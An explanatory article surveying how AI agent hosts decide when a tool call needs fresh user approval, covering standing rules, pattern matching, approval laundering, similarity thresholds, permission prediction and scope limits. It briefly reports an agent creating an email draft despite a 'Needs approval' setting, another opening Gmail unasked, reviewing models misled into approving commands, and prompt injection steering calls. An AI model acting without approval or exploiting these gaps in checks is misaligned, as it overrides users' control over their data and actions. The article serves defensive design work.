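# When an AI agent's action is new enough to need fresh approval

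## How agents ask for approval and reuse it

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as language models combined with non-AI components that call and execute external tools. Text the model produces can therefore set off actions such as searching a folder, running a shell command or sending an email. Some actions can delete files or send private data to strangers, so most agent products ask the user for permission before the riskier ones. Many also store the answer, so after one approval, later actions may run without another request. Products and researchers differ on which later actions that approval should cover.

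### Tool calls and where they stop

A tool call is one operation that an agent asks to perform. It consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool acts on. In an example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the tool's name is "search" and its only argument is the query "otters". An email tool would take a recipient, a message and perhaps an attachment.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The host is the application the user works in, such as a code editor. The client contains the agent's logic and issues tool calls through the host. Servers provide the tools but have no information about what the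 user intended or permitted. Any check on the user's behalf therefore has to happen in the host, after the model proposes a call and before the server receives it.

MCP leaves the design of that check to whoever builds the host. Its July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking. Two months earlier, Li and colleagues pointed out that the protocol had no way to tie consent to particular arguments or to revoke it. The July version also dropped protocol-level sessions, so each request is now self-contained. The host has to keep any record of past approvals and decide what each one covers.

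Hosts differ in when they stop a call for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogued 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause during a task for a person's decision. Some ask for approval on nearly every action. Others ask when a call matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when its estimated risk passes a threshold. Others use a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can act without reaching the rest of the system, and ask only when a call would leave it.

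Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the sandbox design. In the preset that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends for version-controlled folders, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking. It asks before editing anything outside that folder or using the network, and it always asks before calling a connected tool advertised as destructive. OpenAI also lists browser access to a new website among the actions that need review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, bases approval on the type of tool instead. According to Anthropic, reading a file in Manual mode needs no approval, while shell commands and file edits generally do.

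The reviewer is sometimes a second AI model. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a reviewing model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Codex offers a similar option that is off by default. A decision by a person or a model is a fresh review if it does not rely on an earlier approval. Earlier approvals can still be reused when the reviewer is a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in auto mode checks the user's stored rules first, and in most cases a matching "allow" rule allows the call before the reviewing model sees it. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows every shell command, when it enters auto mode.

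### The usual answers and how long they last

The most common prompt in the systems that Wang and colleagues examined offers "allow" and "deny" with an option to save the choice. A saved choice that lets later actions run without fresh review is a standing rule. *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon's public Cloudscape Design System guidelines, gives a simple version of this menu. "Allow this time" covers a single use. "Allow for this chat" covers every later use of the same tool or command in the conversation, and "Always allow" extends that to all conversations.

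Products depart from this menu in several ways. The table below draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's (2026) account of Codex, and Michael and Roesner's hands-on tests of five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026.

| Product | Answer | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell command | "Yes" | The command on screen | One call |
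| Claude Code, shell command | "Yes, and don't ask again for…" | Commands that fit the pattern on screen | Permanently, in that project |
| Claude Code, file edit | Allow for the session | File edits | Until the session ends |
| Codex | Approve once | The action | One call |
| Codex | Approve for the session | That type of action | Until the session ends |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | One permission, such as creating email drafts | Until the user changes the setting |
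| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Grant access to a folder | An operation such as reading or deleting files there | The session, including when the user reopens it later |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve | The action | One call; no approval in advance |

The fifth agent tested, ChatGPT's agent mode, has no row in the table because it showed no approval prompts. It works in a remote browser where the researchers could not set permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking.

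How much an approval covers is separate from how long it lasts. In Anthropic's published sample prompt, the command awaiting approval is "npm test", which runs a project's tests. The lasting option covers "npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. A user who picks it approves every command that matches the pattern after seeing only one of them. The prompt does show the pattern, and Claude Code withholds the lasting option when it cannot show everything the option would allow. Codex's "type of action" is an even less precise description, and Amazon's guidelines attach permission to a tool's name, regardless of its arguments.

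In Claude Code, answering "No" rejects only that one call, so a lasting ban requires a separate "deny" rule. Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, so a narrow "allow" rule cannot make an exception to a broad "deny" rule.

An option's label does not always match its effect. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking when it was set to "Needs approval", and they reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. The chatbot's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the old folder permissions, but an older session kept them when reopened. The researchers found no way to revoke them permanently except by using operating-system settings or removing the app.

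Standing rules are generally easier to create than to undo. Wang and colleagues found that permissions in production systems mostly widen over a session, and they counted only two of the 21 systems as supporting any narrowing. That count seems strict, since Claude Code lets users remove a rule through a dialog, and the change takes effect at the next tool call. But Wang and colleagues add that users rarely narrow a boundary once they have expanded it. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission, two of them only between sessions. Another two turn each answer into policy and give users no way to prevent or reverse the update. Such designs assume that one decision holds in all future circumstances, which Michael and Roesner doubt.

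*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a more careful permission system for add-on agent skills. When a user chooses "Allow this session", the system copies the limits of the original policy entry into the new permission. This stops repeat prompts without expanding the set of resources the skill can reach. The evaluation ran without interactive prompts, so it doesn't show how people would use the option.

### Missed review and needless review

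A rule for reusing approvals takes the record of a user's past approvals, *H*, and a new tool call, *c*, and returns one of three results: allow, ask or deny. Li and colleagues define the problem in nearly the same way but add the current policy as an input.

A call is covered if an earlier approval or standing rule counts as authorising it, and novel otherwise. Whether a call is novel mostly determines whether the decision is "allow" or "ask". A "deny" usually happens because the call is explicitly banned or because there is no one to ask. For example, Claude Code has a mode for unattended runs that refuses nearly every call that would otherwise trigger an approval prompt.

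The rule can go wrong in two ways. A missed review happens when an old approval lets through an action that the person who gave it would have wanted to be asked about. Li and colleagues describe a user who permanently allows a file-search tool so that an agent can find pricing data in a sales folder. The agent later searches the user's whole home directory, and the host allows it because the tool is the same. A needless review happens when the host asks again about something the earlier approval was meant to cover. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code.

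Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Let *K* be the set of calls that the rule covers, and *W* the set of calls that the user would be content to let run on the earlier approval. Missed reviews are the calls in *K* but not in *W*, and needless reviews are the calls in *W* but not in *K*. As *K* grows, needless reviews fall or stay level, while missed reviews rise or stay level. Shrinking *K* does the reverse. If *K* is empty, the agent asks about every call and no reviews are missed. If *K* contains every call, the agent never asks, so the rule gives the user no protection.

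A designer who only expands or shrinks *K* faces this trade-off. Changing the shape of *K* may avoid it, because a better-shaped set can include more of *W* and less of what lies outside it. The definition of novelty is therefore worth debating separately from how strict a product should be.

*W* is hard to know because it consists of answers to questions nobody has asked the user yet. Past approvals reveal a few points in it but little about the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with simulated users of an assistant that turned one decision into a broader rule, and reports that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. A missed review can also do more harm than a needless prompt, since it can expose a company's payroll while the prompt takes only seconds. But too many prompts also cause harm, because users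 who face them often grant more than they should.

### One approved email and five later calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a financial summary to the firm's auditor. The host displays a call to the email tool, with the auditor's address as recipient and summary.pdf as the attachment, and the user approves it. Five later calls follow:

- A: the identical call, in the same task.
- B: an email to the same auditor, with summary_v2.pdf attached.
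- C: an email to an outside address, with payroll.xlsx attached.
- D: the identical call, except that summary.pdf now contains raw client records.
- E: the identical call in an unrelated task, prompted by text on a web page that the agent has read.

Most users would be content for A to run, perhaps because the first message bounced. Nearly all would want to be asked before C and D, but call D doesn't show that anything has changed, because its argument includes only the file's name, not its contents. Call E looks like a prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads steers it as though the user had written it. B is debatable. The auditor probably needs a corrected summary, but the user hasn't seen what the new version contains.

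The usual menu handles these cases badly because none of its options depends on how the calls differ. If the user chose "Allow this time", the host asks about all five, and at least the prompt for A is unnecessary. If the user chose "Always allow" for the email tool, all five run, including the one involving the payroll file. Li and colleagues use almost the same case to criticise permissions that cover a whole tool, because one click on an email tool authorises any recipient and any attachment. If the user gave permission for the session, A to D run as long as they fall within it, and the host asks about E only if the user happened to open a new session for the unrelated task.

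A host could use four main tests to decide whether a call needs fresh approval. The first is whether the call's text differs from that of the approved email, as it does in B and C but not in A, D or E. The second is whether its meaning or scope differs, including what it reads, where it sends data and what it changes. By this test C is clearly new, but B may not be. The third is whether the context differs, meaning the task, the session, the source of the request and what has happened since the approval. E stands out here. The fourth test replaces novelty with consequences. The host would ask whenever a call could do serious harm, even if the user had approved similar calls many times, and would let harmless calls run even if they were new.

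## Matching the text of an approved action

Under the simplest definition of novelty, a call is novel unless its text matches a call or template the user has approved. The host can check this using only the tool's name, the arguments and the stored rules, without working out what the call will do or why the agent proposed it. Most standing rules in Claude Code and Codex work this way.

### From one command to a whole tool

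Products let users choose how much of an action's text has to match the approved action. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes the menu in the code editor VS Code, which lets users approve the exact command, every command with a given prefix, or all terminal commands. Users separately choose how long the approval lasts.

Exact matching is the narrowest choice. Salesforce offers it in Agentforce, its development assistant, which then skips the approval request only if a command matches a listed one character for character. In Claude Code, a shell rule with no asterisk covers one exact command. Such rules suit commands that an agent repeats word for word, like `npm test`. They are little help with `git commit -m "Fix typo"`, which saves changes under a short description, because the next commit will have a different description and so count as new.

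Pattern rules cover more. In Claude Code, an asterisk in a shell rule stands for any text, including spaces, and the words before the first asterisk limit what the rule covers. The rule `git log *` covers only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` covers everything the version-control program git can do. The space in `ls *` limits it to commands that list files, while `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program. Claude Code shows a warning at startup if an "allow" rule has an asterisk before the subcommand, as in `git * main`, because the asterisk then stands for any git operation.

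Codex compares commands word by word, so a rule for `ls` doesn't match `lsof`. OpenAI's *Rules* defines a pattern as a list of words that a command must begin with, and any position in the list can hold alternatives. One rule that OpenAI uses internally covers `gh pr` followed by either `view` or `list`, which lets Codex read proposed code changes on GitHub. The words must also be in the right order, so a rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, but it would if the option were moved to the end. An "allow" rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so an overly broad pattern removes both the sandbox and the prompt.

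One line of shell text can join several commands, so a line that starts with an approved command may also run unapproved ones. Claude Code therefore splits the line and requires every part to be allowed. If the user permanently approves `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` needs no approval. Codex splits simple chains the same way. If the line contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex treats the whole script as one command, and a rule for the script's first few words no longer matches.

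Anthropic acknowledges that patterns for limiting a command's arguments are fragile. A rule meant to restrict downloads to GitHub may cover addresses that begin with "http" and miss those that begin with "https". When a command is written in an unexpected way, the user just gets an extra prompt if the rule is an "allow" rule, but a "deny" rule can fail to block the command. Anthropic says that a "deny" or "ask" rule of this kind is not a security boundary around a program, and it recommends the sandbox for limits that shouldn't depend on the command's text.

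Whole-tool approval ignores the arguments. In Claude Code, a rule with only the shell tool's name covers every shell command. For tools connected through MCP, a rule can name one tool or all the tools on a server. If an MCP rule in a settings file also sets a condition on the arguments, Claude Code skips the rule, so a user who connects an email tool can't save a rule for one recipient. They can answer a prompt for each email, allow all emails, or write a hook, a small program that checks each call before it runs.

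Like Li and colleagues, *ToolFence* (2026) objects to whole-tool approval because it leaves the agent free to choose any recipient. Its proposed authorisation system marks such arguments as sensitive and limits them based on the user's request. Progent, another research system, also has rules that cover both tool names and arguments. According to the survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a language model drafts Progent's rules, a deterministic check applies them to each call, and any change that would expand the agent's privileges requires approval. Unless the host pins the tool's definition, whole-tool approval also assumes that the tool behind the name stays the same.

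The three widths nest inside one another. If *K* is the set of calls that a rule covers, then

*K*(exact) ⊆ *K*(pattern) ⊆ *K*(whole tool),

provided that the pattern fits the approved call and applies to the same tool. Choosing a wider rule therefore brings the trade-off that comes with any expansion of *K*.

### Why use a fixed rule

A text rule always gives the same result for the same call, but a reviewing model may not. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe Codex's reviewing model as a compromise that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Their testers found cases where the model could be misled into approving commands. OpenAI is working on fixes, but Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

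An agent's arguments also can't change the result of a text rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model doesn't see the agent's own messages, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. Even without those messages, the reviewing model missed some dangerous actions. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said or approved as consent to it. Exact matching can't make that mistake, because an approval covers only identical text.

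Hostile text on a web page can change which calls an agent proposes, but not which calls a rule covers. In Claude Code, ordinary program code enforces the rules, so instructions to the model don't alter them. This protection depends on keeping the agent from editing the rules. Codex's default sandbox makes the project's `.codex` folder, which stores project rules, read-only.

People can also read and test these rules before an agent starts work. OpenAI's internal rules include short justifications, such as "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging" (Kubernetes runs software across many machines). Someone writing a Codex rule can list commands that should match and commands that shouldn't, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. A separate command shows which rules apply to a given command and the strictest decision among them. In Claude Code, a dialog lists every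 rule and the file it comes from, and teams can keep shared rules under version control, where colleagues can review changes.

Text matching also costs little to run. *ToolGuardian*, which writes its security policies as logic rules, notes that a language model adds a cost to every decision, while fixed rules add none once written. But *ToolGuardian* (2026) also warns that deterministic rules can still be incorrect. A rule that is wrong or missing an exception gives the same wrong answer every time. For example, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had a rule covering every command that begins with `python`. Such a rule is consistent and easy to read, but it lets the agent run almost any Python program outside the sandbox.

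### Three rules applied to the auditor's email

The table uses the approved email to the auditor to compare three widths of approval: exact matching, a pattern rule that covers any email to the auditor's address, and approval of the whole tool. It shows what each can and can't catch.

| Later call | Exact matching | Any email to the auditor | Whole email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical call, same task | Runs | Runs | Runs |
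| B: same recipient, summary_v2.pdf | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| C: outside address, payroll.xlsx | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| D: identical call, but the file now holds client records | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| E: identical call, unrelated task, prompted by a web page | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Whole-tool approval, like "Always allow" in the usual menu, lets all five calls run. Exact matching stops the payroll email in C, but it also prompts for B and misses D and E. The pattern rule stops C without prompting for B, so it does better than either extreme if the user is content for the auditor to receive any file. However, it would also let the agent email the payroll file to the auditor.

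D and E have the same text as A, so a host that compares only text must either ask about all three or let all three run, however wide or narrow the match is.

### When the same command does different work

Software developers run into the problem in call D all the time, because many commands run instructions stored in other files. With the package manager npm, the command `npm run build` runs whatever build script the project defines. If someone changes the script, the same command does something else. Installing a package can also run setup scripts, and saving changes with git can trigger a hook, a script that runs automatically at certain steps.

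*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested Claude Code in a project whose hook added all changed files to every commit. The user had approved an exact commit command, which the agent later ran unchanged. In nine of 20 runs, the commit included an unrelated edit that the approval didn't mention. A defence that ties an approval to the exact tool, arguments and session, among other fields, made no statistically significant difference in this test because none of those fields had changed.

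Claude Code asks before running a command line that changes to a different directory and then uses git, because git could run hooks stored there.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this gap between a command and the work it starts in *Agent Approval Laundering*. Approval laundering occurs when an earlier approval comes to authorise an action that whoever gave it never judged. Zhang and colleagues examine the form in which the stored approval names the command correctly but omits one of its effects, while Wang distinguishes six forms.

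Zhang and colleagues built two simple projects to isolate the problem. Both used the same command, `npm run build`, and the same package.json, the file that tells npm which script to run. Only the script differed. Both versions wrote a file, but one then made a network request to an address on the same machine. The researchers' policy allowed programs to run and write files but prohibited network use, so it required allowing one command and blocking the other, even though their text was identical.

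They prove that no rule can get both decisions right if it receives identical information in the two cases. For the proof, let *x* be everything the rule can read, including the command. Suppose *x* is the same for both runs, but the user would want the first to go ahead and would want to be asked about the second.

1. The rule's answer depends only on *x*. The rule may use chance, so let *p* be the probability that it asks when it receives *x*.
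2. Because *x* is the same in both runs, the rule asks with probability *p* in each.
3. In the first run, asking is a mistake. The probability of a needless review is therefore *p*.
4. In the second run, failing to ask is a mistake. The probability of a missed review is therefore 1 − *p*.
5. The two error probabilities add up to *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, so they can't both be zero.

A rule without randomness has *p* equal to 0 or 1, so it is always wrong in one of the two cases. A rule that tosses a fair coin is wrong half the time in each. Allowing the rule to deny calls doesn't help, because a denial would be wrong in both cases, which would make the two error probabilities add up to more than 1.

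Randomness doesn't reduce the average cost of the errors either. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the runs that look like *x* need review, and that a missed review costs *k* times as much as a needless one. The expected cost per run, measured in needless reviews, is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*kq*.

This expression is linear in *p*, so either always asking or never asking minimizes it. Always asking is better when *kq* is greater than 1 − *q*. For example, if one run in 100 needs review, always asking is better only if a missed review is more than 99 times as bad as a needless prompt.

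The proof also applies to people and reviewing models when they have only the same information. A user who sees `npm run build` in a prompt can't tell the two projects apart without opening the script or already knowing what it does. Anthropic's reviewing model can take a script into account if the agent wrote it earlier in the session, because the text appears in a previous tool call. But Anthropic hides the results of tool calls from the model, so the model may never receive a script that came with the project.

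The result no longer applies once the rule can read something that differs between the cases. In the email example, the host could store a hash of the attachment, a short code computed from the file's contents. Call D would then differ from A, and the host would ask about it. The host would also ask if someone had only corrected a spelling mistake in the summary. Call E would still run, because its text and attachment both match the approved email.

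### How much approval records leave out

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often approval records omit effects, by comparing 111 records with evidence of what happened when the command or tool ran. The cases covered nine ways one action can start further work, including package scripts, git hooks, container builds and MCP connections. They sorted effects into six broad classes: running a process, changing a file, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container and using an MCP tool. They counted a gap when a record left out at least one class of effect that occurred.

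They then checked how many gaps remained as they added information that was available before the action ran. The first check used only the fields in the approval record. The second added general knowledge about the command, such as that installing packages writes files. The third added details from the project's scripts and configuration files.

| Information used | All 111 records | 60 test cases | 40 cases comparing agent products | 11 runs of public projects |
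|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval record only | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Plus general knowledge of the command | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Plus project files | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

General knowledge of the command closed 23 of the 40 gaps. A developer would expect many of the omitted effects. In one run on Vite, a web development tool, the approval record listed only a process, but the package installation also wrote files. The drawback is that general knowledge also led to a prediction of network use, which the researchers didn't observe in that run. The two gaps that remained in public projects came from calls to a documentation tool that contacted a remote server. The approval record named the tool, but only the project's configuration file showed the connection.

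The 40 gaps are not 40 security failures. Zhang and colleagues had evidence that someone or something had permitted the action in only eight of them, and none of the 40 met their full standard for linking an approval to the exact files and execution that followed. They also chose cases in which one action was likely to start others, so the numbers don't show how common such gaps are in everyday work. The six classes are also coarse. "Changing a file" could mean producing normal build output or overwriting something important. These limits matter for the practical case for changing approval systems, which depends on the counts, although the proof does not.

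### Adding predicted effects to an approval

Zhang and colleagues propose an effect-bound approval record as a remedy. Before the decision, a program reads the project's scripts and configuration files and predicts which classes of effect the command will have. The system stores that prediction with the command, along with hashes of the files the program read. The user or policy then decides on the command and its predicted effects together. After the command runs, the system can add evidence of what happened, but it can't change what the original approval included.

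An approval of `npm run build` would then apply to a particular version of the build script. If the script changed, the old approval would no longer be enough. Applied strictly, this could become tiresome in ordinary development, because an agent could need a new decision each time it edited a build script and rebuilt the project.

The researchers fixed their prediction program before testing it on 18 workflows from 18 projects that it hadn't encountered. Half were low-risk controls or cases in which they expected no additional effect. Seventeen of the workflows ran. On average, the program predicted 93% of the classes of effect that occurred in each workflow, compared with 77% for predictions based on general knowledge of the command. It was no more likely than those predictions to include effects that didn't occur. Across the 17 workflows, it missed 3 effects, while they missed 10.

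The improvement came with many more prompts. The policy requested another approval in 17 of the 18 cases, including eight of the nine controls. Nine of those requests were for workflows whose classes of effect were all already listed in the command-only record. A user would see almost as many prompts as under a policy that always asked, although each prompt would contain more information. Processing time was minor by comparison, at under a fifth of a second in nearly all the timing tests.

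The researchers also tried a policy of asking for approval only when the program predicted an additional effect or issued a warning. On the same data, this reduced requests from 17 to 7, but two of the seven workflows in which the command-only record had omitted an effect now went ahead without another request. Because the researchers tested this policy after collecting the results, its performance on new projects is uncertain.

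The prediction program can also fail when a script's wording changes. On the original `npm run build` pair, a check that used its predictions allowed the local script and blocked the one that used the network. When the researchers rewrote the network script in five ways, the check blocked three versions and wrongly allowed two. The program reads more than the command, but it still has to predict what a script will do from its wording.

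## Comparing the meaning and scope of actions

A host can judge a new call by its meaning or scope instead of its wording. To compare meaning, it can measure how similar the call is to calls the user has approved, and let it run if it is close enough. To compare scope, it can check for containment, which means working out what the call reads, where it sends data and what it changes, and letting it run only if all of this stays within limits the user has approved. Both methods need something to interpret the call, usually an AI model, so they are somewhat less predictable than a text rule.

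### Measuring similarity

Most systems measure similarity by turning each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An embedding model produces these vectors so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The system then calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |*a*| is the length of vector *a*. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A host using this test would compare a new call with every approved call and treat the new call as covered if its highest score reached a chosen threshold.

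Counting words is enough to show how a threshold works. The approved email can be written as "send email to auditor with attachment summary.pdf". Each call becomes a vector with one position per word, which is 1 if the call contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. Every version of the email has seven different words, so the cosine between two versions is the number of words they share divided by seven.

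- A repeats the approved email, so it scores 7/7, or 1.
- B changes the attachment, so it scores 6/7, or about 0.86.
- C changes the recipient and the attachment, so it scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

With a threshold of 0.80, A and B run and the host asks about C, which is probably what the user wants. Raising the threshold to 0.90 adds a prompt for B, while lowering it to 0.70 lets the payroll email go out without one.

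Call F sends the approved summary.pdf to the outside address. It changes one word, so it also scores 0.86, and no threshold can allow B but block F.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes the general form of this problem for semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. In practice, a wrong match often scores at least as high as a right one, and when it does, any similarity threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one.

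A trained embedding model would do better than word counts in some ways. For instance, it might recognise summary_v2.pdf as a version of summary.pdf. But a general measure of meaning is not designed to treat the recipient as more important than the file name.

A semantic cache reuses an earlier answer when a new request is close enough in meaning, and an agent can use the same test to decide whether an earlier approval covers a new action. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed about 210,000 requests from two public benchmarks. With a loose fixed threshold, the cache gave a wrong answer to between 11% and 34% of requests. For example, questions about pausing and cancelling a subscription can score as highly similar but need different answers. The true error rates are probably lower, because a human check found mistakes in the benchmarks' labels for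 very similar pairs. But wrongly reusing an approval can be more harmful than returning a wrong cached answer, which may only confuse someone, because the agent could send a file to a stranger.

How strict a given threshold is also depends on the embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) used a cosine threshold of 0.55 with one model. Under a second model, pairs of unrelated questions scored above 0.55 on average, so almost any pair would have counted as a match, and the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.85. A host that changed its embedding model without resetting the threshold could start approving nearly everything.

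### Small edits with large effects

Changing a single word can reverse an instruction, even though a faithful restatement may replace nearly every word. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a deployed check on whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. The check was supposed to flag any rewrite with a similarity score below 0.60, but it flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. The check was worst at noticing changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should".

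This matters for approvals because a single argument, such as an amount, a path or an address, often makes a tool call dangerous.

Frias's test sets were small, one person labelled them, and only one deployed system went through the full audit. The two strongest embedding set-ups also did fairly well at telling reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same amount of wording. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) found that further training can make embedding models much better at handling negation. But when Frias put a stronger embedding model into the deployed check, the check did no better than chance on texts from a separate source.

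A second model could check the uncertain cases. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a cache that reused an answer if similarity was at least 0.97, rejected it if similarity was low, and sent anything in between to a checking model. A perfect checker would have increased the share of requests answered from the cache by 20 to 28 percentage points without raising the error rate. An off-the-shelf checker gained at most 3.1 points on one benchmark and made results worse on the other. After training on examples from the same dataset, the checker beat the fixed threshold in all 18 comparisons. On several years of customer-support messages, however, the training became harmful because the share of correct matches changed over time.

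An approval system would therefore need examples of approvals that it reused correctly and incorrectly, and a user's past approvals supply few of these.

The right way to compare requests depends on what is being reused. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) describes AgentReuse, which stores an agent's plans and reuses one if a new request scores at least 0.75 for similarity to an earlier one. It removes the arguments before comparing requests. This works for plans because the same steps can serve many destinations or dates. It would be a mistake for approvals, because the email to the auditor and the email to a stranger would count as the same request.

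### Predicting the user's answer

A model can also predict whether a user would approve a new request by comparing it with the user's past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a permission assistant that does this to predict whether the user would let an agent share a piece of their data with a tool.

In one study, 205 people in the United States each received 20 permission questions about imagined requests to a personal assistant. Five of the questions concerned data that the task didn't need. Participants could choose to always share, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share.

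The assistant's language model reads some background about the user and their past decisions, each listed with the original request, the tool and the type of data. A separate program finds people who have answered similarly and passes its most confident predictions to the language model.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were "always share". The assistant would have shared the data for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

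Wu and colleagues also tried acting only on confident predictions. Accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these predictions covered 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the assistant would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would get about 149 wrong.

A short history of the user's decisions improved accuracy considerably. With no past decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing. With decisions from one to four earlier queries, it rose to 77.7%. Each query could involve several types of data, so the user could have made more than one decision per query.

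The assistant did worst for people whose answers varied. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social media, and the assistant was right only 49% of the time. Accuracy also varied by type of data, with predictions correct 100% of the time for hobbies and 59.1% of the time for payment details. Most of the payment errors were needless refusals, which are annoying but safer than sharing data the user wanted to withhold.

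Wu and colleagues left the "ask me next time" answers out of the test data, so the assistant learned to predict yes or no, but not when people want to be asked. This is a more basic limitation for deciding what counts as novel. The assistant can also learn people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed the task needed the data it requested, they shared that data about 78% of the time.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction to a coding agent. The system scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the edit and the number of earlier approvals and denials. Actions that score above the higher of two cut-offs run silently, those between the cut-offs run and appear in a summary, and the rest go to the developer.

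Hedwig was tested on 11 file-writing operations with simulated developers. For a cautious developer, it requested review of all four operations that a judging model marked as needing it, plus two that didn't. For a permissive one, it requested review four times when none was needed. This is too little data to show how well the method would work for real developers. Repeated approvals can also make Hedwig less likely to request review of later changes in the same part of a project, so the set of actions that run without review can gradually widen.

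Correctly predicting that a user would approve an action is not the same as having their permission. If the action turns out badly, the user cannot find their approval for it, because they never gave it.

### Sorting tools by what they do

A host can avoid comparing actions by sorting them into categories such as sending, spending and deleting, and applying one rule to each category. This works only if the host can assign the categories reliably. Ting Yan tested four ways of assigning them in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Three people labelled 120 tools using each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan then measured how often each method matched their labels, both on the complete set of action labels and on the main action alone.

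| Method | Complete set of labels | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the tool's name, description and inputs | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Look for action words such as verbs | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Assign a broad level: read, write or admin | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copy the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Copying from the most similar tool was by far the worst way to find the main action. Frias found the same weakness in another setting. Two email tools can have nearly identical descriptions even though one sends messages and the other deletes them.

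The language model did much better. Its figures include 20 tools that Yan had used to improve the model's instructions. On the other 100, it matched the main action 90.0% of the time and the complete set 69.0%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on ordinary tools may be higher.

When Yan simulated a user who had banned a category of action, the remaining errors meant that the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the share of needless prompts or blocks to 7%. The model was confident in most of its mistakes.

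Yan's system also labels the tool once and does not check the arguments of each call. An email tool therefore stays in the "send" category whether the message goes to the auditor or to a stranger. A host has to describe the individual call to distinguish these two cases.

### Setting limits on each part of a call

ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues propose for MCP tools, describes every call in four parts and then checks whether each part lies within a limit the user has approved.

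| Part | Possible labels | When one value lies within another |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the data comes from | One file, its folder, the local machine, the internal network, the public internet, or the agent's own working memory | A file lies within its folder, and the folder within the local machine. The internal network lies within the public internet. Working memory is separate. |
| Destination: where the data goes | The same labels | The same ordering |
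| Sensitivity | Not sensitive, sensitive | Every label on the call must also be in the limit |
| Effects | Read, write, delete, execute, start a new process | Every effect of the call must also be in the limit |

Let a call be φ = (*s*, *d*, *T*, *E*), where *s* is its source, *d* its destination, *T* its set of sensitivity labels and *E* its set of effects. Let φ′ = (*s*′, *d*′, *T*′, *E*′) be an approved limit. Writing ⊑ for "lies within" and ⊆ for "is a subset of", the rule is

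φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if *s* ⊑ *s*′, *d* ⊑ *d*′, *T* ⊆ *T*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′.

All four conditions must hold. A call that matches three parts perfectly and exceeds the limit on the fourth is outside it.

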